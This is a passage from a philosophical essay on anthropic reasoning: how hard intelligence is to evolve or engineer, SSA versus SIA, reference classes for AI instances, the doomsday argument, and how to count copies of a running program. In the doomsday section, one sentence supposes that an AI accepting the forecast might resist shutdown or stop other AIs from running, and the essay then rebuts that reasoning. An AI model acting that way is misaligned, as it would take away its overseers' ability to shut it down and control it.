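The selection effect guarantees only that intelligence evolved once, among our own ancestors. Clever animals on other branches of the tree of life are therefore evidence about how easily intelligence evolves.

Our last common ancestor with octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow called Betty who bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that complex neural circuits probably arose independently in birds and mammals. *Time in mind* reports that cuttlefish can recall where and in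 what circumstances they learned something, although their brains have no hippocampus. Intelligence also doesn't seem to require a rich social life, since *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* describes octopuses and their relatives as largely solitary.

A second origin is much more informative than the first. If a step happens at a constant rate, with an average wait of β, the chance that it happens at least once more in a period τ is

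1 − e^(−τ/β)

The chance that an evolutionary step happens again within 500 million years is 39% if the average wait is a billion years and 0.05% if it is a trillion. Finding a second case therefore favours the shorter wait by nearly 800 to 1. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, conclude that a step that happened twice independently cannot be exceptionally unlikely. Multicellular life, for example, seems to have evolved more than 40 times.

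Octopuses and crows don't fully show that intelligence evolves easily. They inherited neurons from an ancestor they share with humans, and neurons evolved only once, so that step could have required great luck. The luck could also have been in some less obvious feature of the ancestor. Eyes, for example, evolved many times but always use proteins that the common ancestor already had. It is also unclear whether natural selection could have built on a crow's brain to reach human-level intelligence. A crow's brain may be like a chess program, which beats people at chess but which nobody could easily adapt to other tasks.

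No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. *Limits to Learning* describes it as a puzzle that so many distant lineages, from parrots to dolphins, arrived at similar limits and that only humans went past them. There may be a barrier just above the intelligence of crows. But the first species to pass that level may also prevent others from following, by taking over their habitats or driving them extinct. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, call this pulling up the ladder, though they note that researchers still debate whether humans caused the extinction of the Neanderthals. The absence of other species at our level is therefore weak evidence of a barrier.

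Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, question the comparison between human and animal intelligence. Psychologists look for human abilities in other species and ask whether crows are "feathered apes", but never whether humans are wingless crows. If a crow's problem-solving depends on its beak and wings, perhaps the same ability did not evolve twice. This objection both supports and weakens the argument about AI. Engineers need only one mechanism that works, and if crows and humans solve problems by different means, there is more than one to find. But the more a crow's mechanism differs from ours, the less reason we have to think it could scale up to human-level intelligence.

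### The timing of hard steps

Brandon Carter found another kind of evidence in how late intelligence evolved on Earth. It took about 4 billion years, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion. Carter (1983) saw no reason why the time intelligence typically takes to evolve should match the lifetime of a star. If it usually evolved much faster, we should expect to live on a younger planet. If it usually takes far longer, most planets never produce it, and the few that do tend to produce it late, as Earth did. He concluded that intelligent life is rare.

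In Carter's model, evolution must pass through a sequence of hard steps, each of which is essential and would take longer, on average, than the planet stays habitable. The economist Robin Hanson compared this to picking five locks by trial and error within an hour, when we hear only about the successful attempts. In those attempts, a lock that normally takes 100 hours opens about as quickly as one that takes ten. We can therefore learn very little from the timing about how hard each hard step was.

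The time at which humans appeared gives some evidence of how many hard steps there were. On average, n hard steps divide the habitable period into n + 1 equal parts, the last being the time left over. If humans appeared 80% of the way through, the best fit is four steps. Seven are possible but less likely, since only 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished so early. Carter revised his count upwards in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, lowers the estimate to two or three by allowing 1.5 billion years for slow environmental changes that followed some of the steps, such as the build-up of oxygen.

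The number of hard steps also affects estimates of the computing needed to rerun evolution. A commenter on the forum question *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* imagines that intelligence has a one in 10^20 chance of evolving on a planet in the time available. If there is one hard step, evolution would need about 10^20 times as long to make success likely. If there are ten, 100 times as long would be enough, because the chance grows with the tenth power of the time.

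For AI, the important question is whether the last stretch of evolution, from ape to human, contained a hard step. The person who posted the forum question thinks it was too quick to contain one, while Watson counts the emergence of humans as one of his steps. The answer depends largely on when the step first became possible. In a four-step model, the chance that the last step takes no more than 6 million years, roughly the time since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, is about 0.4%. But Watson sees no reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years, and the chance that the last step takes no more than 500 million years is about 30%. So the step was probably not hard if it needed an ape's brain to start from, but it could have been if a much simpler brain was enough.

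Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turn Carter's argument into a Bayesian calculation. They fix the number of steps and ask what the fossil record implies about the average wait for each. For a single step that took time t on a planet habitable for time L, the likelihood of an average wait β is

(1/β) × e^(−t/β) / (1 − e^(−L/β))

The denominator is the chance that the step happens in time, and dividing by it corrects for the selection effect. With t = 4 and L = 5.2, in billions of years, the likelihood is 0.018 for an average wait of one billion years, 0.165 for ten billion and 0.192 for a million billion. As the average wait grows, the likelihood levels off at 1/L instead of falling to zero, so the record can count against fast steps but can never rule out extremely slow ones.

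One of their models has three steps: the origin of life, complex cells and intelligence. The prior gives equal weight to every order of magnitude of β, up to 10^10 billion years. The probability that intelligence had more than a 1% chance of evolving in time is 27% before they add the fossil dates and 0.2% afterwards. The result depends heavily on the upper limit, because the data fit long waits and extremely long ones about equally well. With a limit of about 6 billion years, there would be an even chance that intelligence evolves on more than 10% of such planets. SIA also reverses the result, because it weights each rate by how often that rate produces observers.

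Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. On their account, humans appeared late because the environment took billions of years to become suitable, and some steps happened only once because the first success blocked later ones. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a version in which the last two steps had to wait for oxygen. They still found a more than 60% probability that the rates were so low that intelligence had less than a one in 10^12 chance of evolving, though this again depends on a prior that allows extremely long waits.

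Even if intelligent life is extremely rare, AI could be easy to build, because engineers already have computers and need not repeat the origin of life or the evolution of the complex cell. The evolution of brains matters most to them, and the evidence against great difficulty is strongest there. The intelligence of octopuses and crows is evidence against a very hard step between the first nervous systems and fairly clever animals, and the timing allows at most one such step since our split from chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not cripple it. That seems right, though a single very hard step since that split could still be crucial for building AI.

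### The same question for a built observer

An AI is no better placed than its makers to judge how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. According to *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025), artificial minds become possible once a civilisation has language, mathematics and technology. Even if an AI was built by another AI, the chain of builders has to start with something that evolved. Every AI will therefore find that intelligence evolved on its makers' planet, however rarely that happens.

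How hard it is to engineer intelligence is a separate question. Purely for illustration, the table uses a success rate of 90% for civilisations that try to build an AI if engineering one is easy, and 1% if it is hard.

| Question | Finding | Probability if easy | Probability if hard | Odds for easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | A human finds that intelligence evolved on her planet | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
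| Evolution | An AI finds that intelligence evolved on its makers' planet | 1 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Engineering | A civilisation tries to build an AI and succeeds | 0.9 | 0.01 | 90 to 1 |

The makers could have observed their own failure, so their success is evidence that engineering is easy. The AI could not have observed that failure, because it would not have existed. If its reference class contains only built minds, all of them observe that engineering succeeded, so SSA leaves the odds that engineering is easy at 1 to 1. The AI still knows that engineering is possible, but not how often it works. Its makers have the same records and arrive at 90 to 1. Thomas's argument about Jack and Jill suggests that the AI should adopt their figure, because the only relevant difference is that the makers know they are the makers and the AI knows it is the product. SIA also gives 90 to 1, since there are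 90 times as many successful civilisations if engineering is easy.

The AI can also look at how long its makers took. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years. If building an AI were a fifth hard step, meaning one that takes longer on average than a planet stays habitable, the chance of finishing it so soon would be about 0.03%. Even an AI that compares itself only with other built minds can use this evidence. But the inference holds only if civilisations last. If they usually collapse within a few thousand years, every AI will find that its makers worked quickly, however hard the task was.

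### Machines that learned from people

By 2026, AI systems were solving long-open mathematical problems, so nobody now needs an argument from evolution to show that engineers can build machines that do mathematics at this level. Mathematics is, however, only one of the domains in Shulman and Bostrom's definition.

It is less clear what this success shows about finding intelligence from scratch, because these systems learned from human text and so started with concepts, notation and proofs that people had already worked out. Barton and Barrett repeat the roboticist Rodney Brooks's remark about early AI, that people had done most of the intelligent work by simplifying the problem before the computer started on it. A model trained on text also gets a great deal of human help, though of a different kind.

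This weakens any inference from the success of AI to the ease of evolving intelligence. Suppose that workable designs for intelligence are extremely rare and that evolution found one by luck. Engineers could still succeed by training machines on what the resulting species wrote. If their chance of success were 0.9 if intelligence evolves easily and 0.6 if it doesn't, success would favour easy evolution by only 1.5 to 1. A machine that reached the same level without human data, built by people who knew nothing about brains, would be much stronger evidence that intelligence evolves easily.

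Humans also learn from other people. *Limits to Learning* draws on Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which attributes much of our species' ability to culture built up over generations. Evolution produced a creature that could learn, and thousands of years of culture then supplied much of what it now knows and can do, so training a machine on human text is closer to our own history than it first appears. But the first people to develop language and mathematics had no such record to learn from, so a model trained on that record does not show that engineers could have built a machine that develops them without it.

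## Which observers an artificial agent should count itself among

An AI that compares itself only with other built minds can reach a different conclusion about how hard such minds are to build than an AI that also counts its makers. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) does not specify which of these reference classes to use. According to *The Noonday Argument* (2021), researchers have not agreed on a single class, or even on whether to use only one, though the boldest applications of SSA use the class of all observers.

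### Four candidates for an AI

Suppose 10^11 humans will ever live, and the number of AI instances ever run will be either 10^9 or 10^12, with the two totals equally likely beforehand. An instance learns that it is among the first 10^9. Whichever total is correct, its own model will be retired after a million runs, all of them among the first 10^9. This example counts each instance as one observer, although how to count parallel runs is disputed.

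| Reference class | Size if the total is 10^9 | Size if the total is 10^12 | SSA odds for the small total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All observers, human and artificial | 1.01 × 10^11 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 11 to 1 |
| AI instances only | 10^9 | 10^12 | 1,000 to 1 |
| Instances of its own model | 10^6 | 10^6 | 1 to 1 |
| Instances with exactly its evidence | same on both | same on both | 1 to 1 |

The same number of observers share the agent's evidence under either total, so the shift in the odds depends only on how many times larger the reference class is under the larger total. Including humans in the class weakens the shift because they make up most of the smaller class.

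The philosopher John Leslie thinks the choice of reference class matters little, because we may pick the class that suits our question, just as someone counting the red balls in an urn can decide where red ends and orange begins. Bostrom replies that two classes can give incompatible answers to the same question. Suppose you are convinced that people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out exactly when humanity does. Your probability that humanity dies out before 2100 will still depend on whether you count yourself among all humans or only among those who know about the discovery.

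*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) defends the use of several reference classes with a geographical example. Its author was born at about 56° north, and the number of people born further south is a reasonable guide to how many were born further north, whether he counts Scots, Europeans or everyone. This works when each class has its own total to estimate, but it doesn't help in Bostrom's example, where both groups die out on the same day and it would be inconsistent to hold two probabilities for that date. An AI would face the same conflict if it expected a worldwide ban to end its own model and all other AIs at once.

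Very narrow reference classes also cause problems. Bostrom considers the class of everyone born on or after the day you were born, which would have made you expect extinction soon after your birth. Similarly, an instance that counted only instances started since midnight would have strong evidence at 12:01 a.m. that AI was about to end. Leslie answers that such a sudden end has a tiny prior probability, but even with a low prior, different classes would still give different probabilities.

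If an agent counts itself only among instances with exactly its present evidence, it can't learn anything from evidence that some instance was bound to receive. This class may still look safest, since the agent could be any of its members. Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, argue that every reference class must include at least these observers, and they assume that computer simulations count.

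For example, a company might run a million instances of an agent, each with its own thermometer, in a building that is at either 20 or 25 degrees. One thermometer in a hundred shows the wrong one of the two temperatures. If both temperatures were equally likely beforehand, an instance that reads 20 should be 99% sure that the building is at 20 degrees. But if it counts itself only among instances with the same evidence, all of them read 20 whatever the building's temperature, so the reading is no evidence about the temperature. Bostrom rejects this minimal class for the same reason. In a large enough universe, some astronomers will get any given reading by accident, so under the minimal class our measurements would not support one cosmological theory over another.

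The class of all instances of one model passes the thermometer test, but its boundary is hard to defend because operators retrain their models, and SSA does not specify whether a slightly retrained model is still the same one. Bostrom suspects that the choice of class will always be partly subjective, like the choice of prior probabilities. He also thinks that the same agent may use different classes at different times, as its information changes.

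### The doomsday argument

The best-known use of SSA is the doomsday argument, developed by Brandon Carter, Leslie and the astrophysicist Richard Gott. It treats a person's place in the order of births as evidence about how many people there will ever be. In Bostrom's example, the total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion, and the smaller total has a probability of 5% based on ordinary evidence about the dangers we face. About 60 billion people have been born. A random member of the smaller population is 1,000 times as likely to have our place in the order, so the probability of the smaller total rises to about 98%. Similarly, if an urn holds either ten numbered balls or a million and you draw number 7, the urn probably holds ten.

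The AI that counts only AIs was certain to be among the first 10^9 instances if the total is 10^9, but had only a 1 in 1,000 chance if the total is 10^12. Starting from even odds, SSA therefore favours the small total by 1,000 to 1.

Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the odds stay even. Before the agent learns its place, SIA favours the large total by 1,000 to 1, because it contains 1,000 times as many instances the agent might be. Learning that it is among the first 10^9 then favours the small total by the same factor. This cancellation does not depend on the reference class.

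Even if we accept SSA, the argument only shifts probabilities, and a strong enough prior can outweigh the shift. A small total also need not mean a catastrophe. Bostrom points out that the human population might shrink, or that our descendants might be too different to belong to our reference class. Similarly, for an AI, a few systems that run for years might replace billions of brief runs, or later systems might be too different to belong to its reference class.

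The argument can also fail if the agent leaves out observers who belong in the reference class. Bostrom imagines that we know of a million civilisations with 200 billion members each and a million with 200 trillion each, and that ours is one of them. Most observers then belong to large civilisations, but only a small fraction of the observers in large civilisations are early. These two effects cancel, so the probabilities stay as they were.

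Unlike humans, who have no records of other civilisations, an AI may have records of other models. Suppose half of a company's models ran for a million instances each and the other half for a billion. An instance of a new model learns that it is among that model's first million. If it counts only its own model's instances, SSA favours early retirement by 1,000 to 1. But every model, short-lived or long-lived, has exactly a million instances in that position. If the instance counts the instances of all the models, it gets even odds, which match the proportions in the company's history.

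### An even chance of the end at every doubling

If the number of AI instances keeps doubling, the doomsday argument seems to lead to an alarming forecast. A random instance has a 50% chance of being in the second half of all instances ever run, so it would expect a 50% chance that AI will end before the total so far has doubled. If the total doubles every year, that is about a 50% chance of an end within the year, and any instance a year later would expect the same.

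This step leaves out the prior. Suppose that numbers double every year until something ends AI, and that ordinary evidence puts the chance of an end at h in any given year. A history that lasts m years longer than this one has (1 − h)^m times the prior probability of a history that ends now, and about 2^m times as many instances. If we divide each prior by the number of instances and add up the results, SSA gives the present year a probability of

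(1 + h)/2

of being the last. With h at 1%, this is 50.5%. The forecast therefore holds up in this model, even when ordinary evidence suggests that the danger is small. SIA gives 1%, the same as the ordinary evidence.

Other priors give very different results. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI ends this year and a 99% chance that it ends next year. SSA then raises the probability that it ends this year to only 2%, because the longer history has twice as many instances. If the 99% chance is instead that AI ends ten years from now, SSA raises the probability to 91%.

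The forecast also depends on continued growth. If numbers double each year and then level off, the total so far is about twice the current year's figure, so the total takes two years to double and another four to double again. If numbers fall quickly, the total may never double, even without a disaster.

Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver objected that guesses of this kind are barely better than tossing a coin. In a population of 1,000, if everyone guesses that the final total is at most twice their place in the order, 501 of them are right. Bostrom replied that they chose the bet from which a believer in the argument expects to gain almost nothing. If everyone instead guesses that the total is at most three times their place, 667 are right.

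But these success rates are calculated per person, and a planner may care about the success rate per year. If the number of AI instances running each year doubles for twenty years and then AI ends, about half of all instances run in the final year, and those that expect the end that year are right. A long-running program that prepared for the end every year would waste its effort in nineteen of the twenty years.

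An AI that accepted the forecast might resist being shut down, or try to stop other AIs from running because it thought they were using up a limited supply of observers. But the argument treats the total number of observers as unknown and gives no reason to think there is a limited supply. Whether an agent should act on these probabilities at all is a separate question, which anthropic decision theory approaches by comparing policies.

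### Being human as evidence against conscious AI

Humans can use similar reasoning to draw conclusions about AI. Suppose that there will be 10^11 humans and either 10^14 conscious AIs or none, with equal prior probability. If there are none, a random conscious observer is certain to be human. If there are 10^14, the chance that the observer is human is 1 in 1,001. Under SSA, someone who finds that she is human should therefore assign a probability of about 1 in 1,000 to the hypothesis that there will be conscious AIs.

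Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, projects that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. He defines digital minds by observable traits such as stable goals and intelligence, and leaves open whether they are conscious.

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, applied this to minds that surpass ours as much as ours surpass a mouse's. If we create one such AI, he argues, there will probably be many, and they will have most of the conscious experience that ever occurs. We should then expect to be among them, but we are human. He concludes that such AIs will probably never be so dominant anywhere in the universe, which makes it less likely that we will create even one.

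Pereira's version needs an extra assumption because humans are already unusual observers. Animals greatly outnumber humans, and many are probably conscious. He therefore weights each moment of experience by the size of the mind that has it. He compares this with saying that water is more typical of the Earth's surface than land, although there are more countries than oceans. With these weights, a human may be fairly typical.

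The weighting has some appeal in its own right, since a barely conscious mind should arguably count for very little. But nobody knows whether the right weights would make humans typical, and Pereira adopts the rule partly because being human would be surprising without it. If human atypicality among animals is a reason to revise the sampling rule, it is hard to see why atypicality among AIs should instead be a reason to doubt that the AIs will exist.

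Pereira also considers ways to reject his premises. One is that future computers might mostly simulate human-level minds. He thinks these are unlikely to offset the superintelligent AIs, because a simulation has fewer resources than the computer that runs it. Another is that superintelligent AIs might not be conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer manipulates symbols without understanding them, just as a person who doesn't know Chinese could answer questions in it by following written instructions. Pereira replies that individual neurons don't understand anything either.

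A later forum post, *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, draws a different conclusion from the same surprise. It suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may well take over the future without being conscious. Its author calls this a musing and is more inclined to think that such reasoning is a poor way for a civilisation to predict its own future, since prehistoric humans could have used it to conclude that modern civilisation was unlikely.

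When this objection is applied to the doomsday argument, Bostrom answers that a good method may mislead people in exceptional positions. If everyone guesses that they are not among the first tenth of humans, 90% will be right. This defence works less well for the argument from being human, because only humans can use that argument. A conscious AI would already know that conscious AIs exist. If such AIs do come to exist, every human who accepted the argument will have been misled.

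One commenter on the post makes the same point with two universes that each contain 10^11 humans, one of which also contains 10^50 conscious AIs. If all the humans conclude, with near certainty, that they are in the universe without conscious AIs, half of them are wrong. Another commenter replies that only a tiny share of all observers are wrong, because the AIs are right. The commenters disagree about whose success should count. Bostrom tentatively suggests following the rule that maximises the expected fraction of its users who are right. The AIs have nothing to infer, so they are not really using the rule. On that reading, only the humans count and the odds stay even. But Bostrom warns that it is hard to say when two observers are following the same rule.

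Another way to block the argument is to leave future minds out of the reference class, because we know that we live before them. Pereira rejects this in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) because dividing observers by time might lead us to put every thought in a class of its own. He cites Leslie's thought experiment in which three people receive emeralds in one century and 5,000 receive them in a later one. If you have an emerald but don't know which century it is, you should bet on the later one. But as Pereira acknowledges, we do know when we live, and this may be a reason to treat the cases differently.

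SIA avoids the problem. It first favours the hypothesis with conscious AIs by 1,001 to 1, but learning that one is human favours the other hypothesis by the same ratio, so the odds return to even. The same calculation also resolves the worry that SIA would make us believe bacteria are conscious because there are so many of them. Conscious bacteria would not add to the number of observers with a human's evidence, so under SIA the number of bacteria gives a human no reason to think they are conscious.

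### The cost of SIA

SIA blocks both the doomsday argument and the argument from being human, but anyone who accepts it must, like the presumptuous philosopher, be nearly certain before any experiment that the more populous of two theories is true. The doomsday argument can't cancel this preference for populous theories, because we don't know our place in the order of all observers in the universe.

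An AI instance can handle a conversation without learning whether a thousand or a trillion instances ran before it. If the total number of instances is equally likely beforehand to be 10^9 or 10^12, an instance that uses SIA and knows nothing about its place among them should favour 10^12 by 1,000 to 1. If the operator's records then favour 10^9 by 100 to 1, the instance should still favour 10^12 by 10 to 1.

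A defender of SIA can reply that most instances that follow it would be right. If a fair coin decided the total in each of many separate worlds, about 1,000 of every 1,001 instances would be in worlds with the larger total. This reply is less convincing when the hypotheses concern the fundamental laws of a single universe, because there is no series of universes in which to count successes. Bostrom sees no relevant difference between the two cases and rejects SIA in both. He adds that SIA would make us certain that the universe is infinite if we gave that any chance, although this seems to be a question for astronomers.

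The physicist Ken Olum has defended the self-indication assumption (SIA) as an answer to the doomsday argument. Bostrom and Ćirković (2003), in *The Doomsday argument and the self-indication assumption*, reply that his defence fails but that we can consistently reject both SIA and the doomsday argument. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* also concludes that avoiding the doomsday argument requires something other than SIA.

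Bostrom relies on the freedom to choose a reference class. An instance that knows it is among the first 10^9 may decide that later instances, which know they are not, are too different to include in its class. Its class is then the same size whichever total is correct, so SSA leaves the odds even. The class can still include instances with different thermometer readings, so the agent can learn from its instruments. But this only makes the doomsday argument optional, since another instance with the same information could choose a wider class and expect the end soon. Someone who thinks the same evidence should lead all rational agents to the same conclusion will find SIA more attractive, despite its bias towards large populations.

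### Marbles instead of observers

To show that these puzzles are not unique to observers, Burock replaces Leslie's emeralds with two groups of green balls, one of three and one of 5,000. If you have a ball and no idea which group it came from, you should give the larger group a probability of 5,000/5,003, as in the emerald case. He also replaces the observers in the presumptuous philosopher thought experiment with marbles. Finding a marble in the room would not persuade anyone that the theory with more marbles was almost certainly true.

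In Burock's view, the inference depends on how the sample came about. For example, one box might hold a single marble and another a hundred. If someone tosses a coin to choose a box and takes a marble from it, the marble gives no evidence about which box it came from. If she instead mixes all the marbles together and picks one at random, it probably came from the box of a hundred. Statisticians have well-developed methods for the second kind of sampling, in which larger groups are more likely to supply the sample. Burock says that SIA wrongly applies these methods to the presumptuous philosopher's case, where only one universe exists and we were bound to find ourselves in it.

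A defender of SIA would deny that we were bound to exist, so the marble example clarifies the disagreement without settling it. It also suggests a way to restate the doomsday argument. Suppose a coin toss chooses between a box of 10^9 numbered tickets and a box of 10^12. If a ticket drawn at random from the chosen box has a number no higher than 10^9, this favours the smaller box by 1,000 to 1. If someone always picks one of the first 10^9 tickets, the number is no evidence about which box was chosen. Humans were not drawn from a box, so we have to argue about which case is closer to ours.

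Burock's argument also bears on whether an observer must be conscious. He describes two robots that wake up lost in a library. When one finds a map marked "You are here", it links "you" to its model of itself, updates its position and finds the way out. If knowing where you are requires only this, he argues, the reference class has to include simple AIs and even car navigation systems. He concludes that we could then use ordinary statistics and would no longer need a special method for observers.

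If unconscious machines can belong to the reference class, the argument from being human changes, because we can no longer explain why we are human by supposing that future AIs will be unconscious. Being human would then be evidence against there being many machines of any kind that can keep track of their own position, yet navigation systems, which do this, are already common. This makes the argument less credible unless there is some reason to count only conscious observers.

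Software may sometimes have the selection process that the human case lacks. Suppose a researcher saves every instance a company has ever run, picks one at random after the last has finished, and restarts it to ask how many there were. If the instance knows this and knows that it was among the first 10^9, the doomsday calculation is ordinary statistics, and the instance should favour the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. If the researcher had decided in advance to question only early instances, the instance's position would be no evidence about the total. An instance that knows how it was selected can reason from that instead of choosing a reference class.

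## What counts as one observer when a program runs many times

SSA and SIA both work by counting observers, so we can't apply either until we decide what counts as one. The examples so far have mostly treated each instance as one observer, but that seems less obvious in the opening case of *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents. An AI agent starts seventeen instances of itself to work on a computer network, and it is unclear whether there is now one agent or seventeen.

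Whether identical runs count as one observer or many can greatly change what an instance should believe. Suppose a fair coin decides how often an operator runs a program. On heads it runs once, and on tails it runs 1,000 times in parallel with the same inputs. If every run is an observer, then under SIA an instance that knows this setup should give heads a probability of 1/1001. If identical runs count only once, there is one observer either way, and heads gets 1/2.

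SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2 under either way of counting if the reference class contains only these runs, because they all share the instance's evidence. The way of counting matters again if the class also includes observers with different evidence. With ten such observers, SSA gives heads about 8% if every run counts separately and 1/2 if identical runs count once.

### One experience or two

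Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, imagines two brains in the same conscious state. The view he calls duplication holds that there are two experiences that feel the same, while unification holds that there is one experience with two physical bases. He sets aside whether there are two persons, since someone might hold that one person can have two experiences at once.

Bostrom argues that the choice between duplication and unification has practical consequences. Suppose someone is about to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If duplication is true, the copy adds a second pain, which is a strong reason not to make it, whereas if unification is true, the copy adds no pain. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of the victim's brain state exists elsewhere.

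If the universe is infinite, as he thinks it probably is, random processes would produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. Under unification, we could then never cause a pain or a pleasure that would not have existed anyway.

His other main argument is about learning from measurements. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In a universe that contains every possible human experience, a few unlucky observers will read 3.1 even if 2.7 is correct. Under duplication, readings of 2.7 are vastly more common if 2.7 is correct, so our reading is good evidence. Under unification, each distinct experience exists once whatever the true temperature is, so our reading is no evidence of that temperature.

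The same problem arises in a finite universe. In the earlier example, a million instances have thermometers, one in a hundred of which is wrong. Suppose the instances are otherwise identical. If we count every run, a reading of 20 is good evidence that the building is at 20 degrees rather than 25. If we count identical runs once, there is one experience of reading 20 and one of reading 25 at either temperature, so an instance learns nothing from its thermometer under SSA or SIA.

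Unification also makes your experience depend on brains in other galaxies. Bostrom points out that, on this view, your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state no other brain has ever been in, and stop at 10:34.

The only explicit defender of unification Bostrom could find was Zuboff (1990), who believes that we are all the same person. Zuboff imagines two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table. A surgeon swaps matching parts, one at a time, until all the matter from each brain is at the other end. If you are one of these brains, you never seem to move at any particular swap, yet you finish at the other end, so Zuboff concludes that you were at both ends all along. Bostrom replies that there are two streams of experience throughout, whether we say that the brains changed places or that they exchanged their matter.

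Some people nevertheless have an intuition that extra copies hardly matter. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, a forum post, Wei Dai imagines that we live in a simulation, with 100 identical copies running on separate servers. The organisation running them is short of money. It can either shut down 99 copies for certain or gamble on a 1% chance of keeping all 100, with a 99% chance of losing them all. The expected number of surviving copies is one in both cases, but Dai prefers the first option and guesses that most people would too.

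After Bostrom's paper came up in the replies, Dai asked whether this preference reflects a belief in unification or a view that two identical experiences are not twice as valuable as one. If it reflects the second, it is no objection to duplication, and SIA depends on the number of observers, not their value. Another commenter suggested that the preference weakens if someone else is certain to keep 50 more copies running. The case therefore seems to be weak evidence for unification, and the problem with thermometers is a serious objection to it.

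### Dividing a computer in two

If two identical computers have two experiences, there must be a point at which one computer becomes two. To find it, Bostrom assumes that a digital computer running the right program would be conscious. His computer is made of copper wires and runs a simulated mind in a simulated world. He divides each wire in stages:

1. Current flows along the wire as the program runs.
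2. We imagine a plane running lengthwise through the middle of the wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. We insert a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was.
4. We cut through the insulation and move the two halves far apart, adjusting the power supply so that each has the original current and voltage.

Doing the same to every memory register and logic gate produces two complete computers. There was one experience at the start and, according to duplication, there are two at the end. The second experience can't appear at step 2, because imagining a plane has no effect on the computer, or at step 4, which only moves apart two systems that were already working independently. If duplication is right, it must therefore appear at step 3.

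The insulation blocks no current, since none was crossing the plane, but it changes what would happen if something went wrong. Before step 3, if something blocked the upper half of a wire, current would flow around the obstacle through the lower half. After step 3, it cannot, and each half of the computer could process different inputs without affecting the other. Bostrom concludes that the number of minds depends on this kind of independence as well as on what the hardware actually does.

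We could also insulate one component at a time. If we double a single logic gate and rejoin the outputs before the next gate, each branch performs only one basic operation separately, which is too simple to produce an experience. If the branches stay separate for longer, each eventually performs enough of the computation to produce a fragment of experience, and that fragment then exists twice. By this reasoning, a spacecraft computer whose three processors compare results after every operation would have one stream of experience, but it would have three if the processors ran separately for an hour and compared only their final answers.

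Insulation can also leak and let signals through at random. To explain what follows, Bostrom considers a single computer with unreliable parts. An AND gate should output 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Suppose every gate is inherently random and gives the right output 99% of the time. A calculation that uses such gates 1,000 times has about one chance in 23,000 of finishing without an error. But imagine one run of a conscious program does, by luck, go exactly as it would on a reliable machine.

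It is unclear whether this computer has really run the program. A computer with perfect gates certainly would have, while one whose gates gave completely random outputs would not have, even if those outputs happened to match. Bostrom finds it implausible that experience disappears suddenly at some exact level of reliability between these extremes. He suggests that the quantity of experience falls gradually, so a computer might have 0.85 of an experience, and two partly separated computers might have 1.78.

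A fractional experience would be as vivid and distinct as a whole one. If the quantity of a pain falls from 1 to 0.3, the pain feels exactly the same to whoever has it. Bostrom says there is less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person has a certain pain than when two people do.

This step is less convincing than the argument about the wire, because a gradual cause can have a sudden effect, as when water cools steadily and then freezes. Bostrom also considers the possibility that there is no definite answer to whether an unreliable computer has run the program. He replies that we could still use fractions to describe such cases more precisely.

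The formulas also work with fractions. If heads produces one full experience and tails produces 0.85 of an identical one, SIA gives heads 1/1.85, or about 54%. Ordinary computer chips are reliable enough that the fraction is very close to 1. For language models, the harder question is how to count observers when many conversations share the same chips.

### Many conversations on one chip

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token requires a forward pass, which is one run through all the model's layers. The processors are expensive, and any reserved for one user would sit idle while that user read or typed, so a server works on many conversations almost simultaneously.

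Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compares such a service to an agency of writers who are all clones. Each time you send a line of dialogue, a different writer may pick up your script, and that writer may add ten words to other people's scripts for every word added to yours. You don't notice, because any writer would have continued your script the same way.

The same cores of a graphics processor (GPU) may handle different layers of a model and different users' text in rapid succession, and even a single response may be spread over several sets of processors. *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment* (Shiller, 2026) contrasts this with the brain, where particular circuits do much the same job for years and serve only one mind.

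Suppose the computations for one conversation would produce consciousness if a computer ran them alone. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, asks what happens when a GPU cluster interweaves them with other computations. He takes two answers from debates about personal identity. Either many minds can exist in one cluster, or the cluster has at most one mind. He finds both positions coherent and sees no clear way to decide between them.

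The difference matters for SIA. Imagine that a fair coin decides whether 100 identical conversations run on 100 separate clusters (heads) or interwoven on one cluster (tails). If each interwoven conversation has its own mind, a mind in one of the 100 conversations should assign heads a probability of 1/2. If an interwoven cluster has at most one mind, the probability should be at least 100/101.

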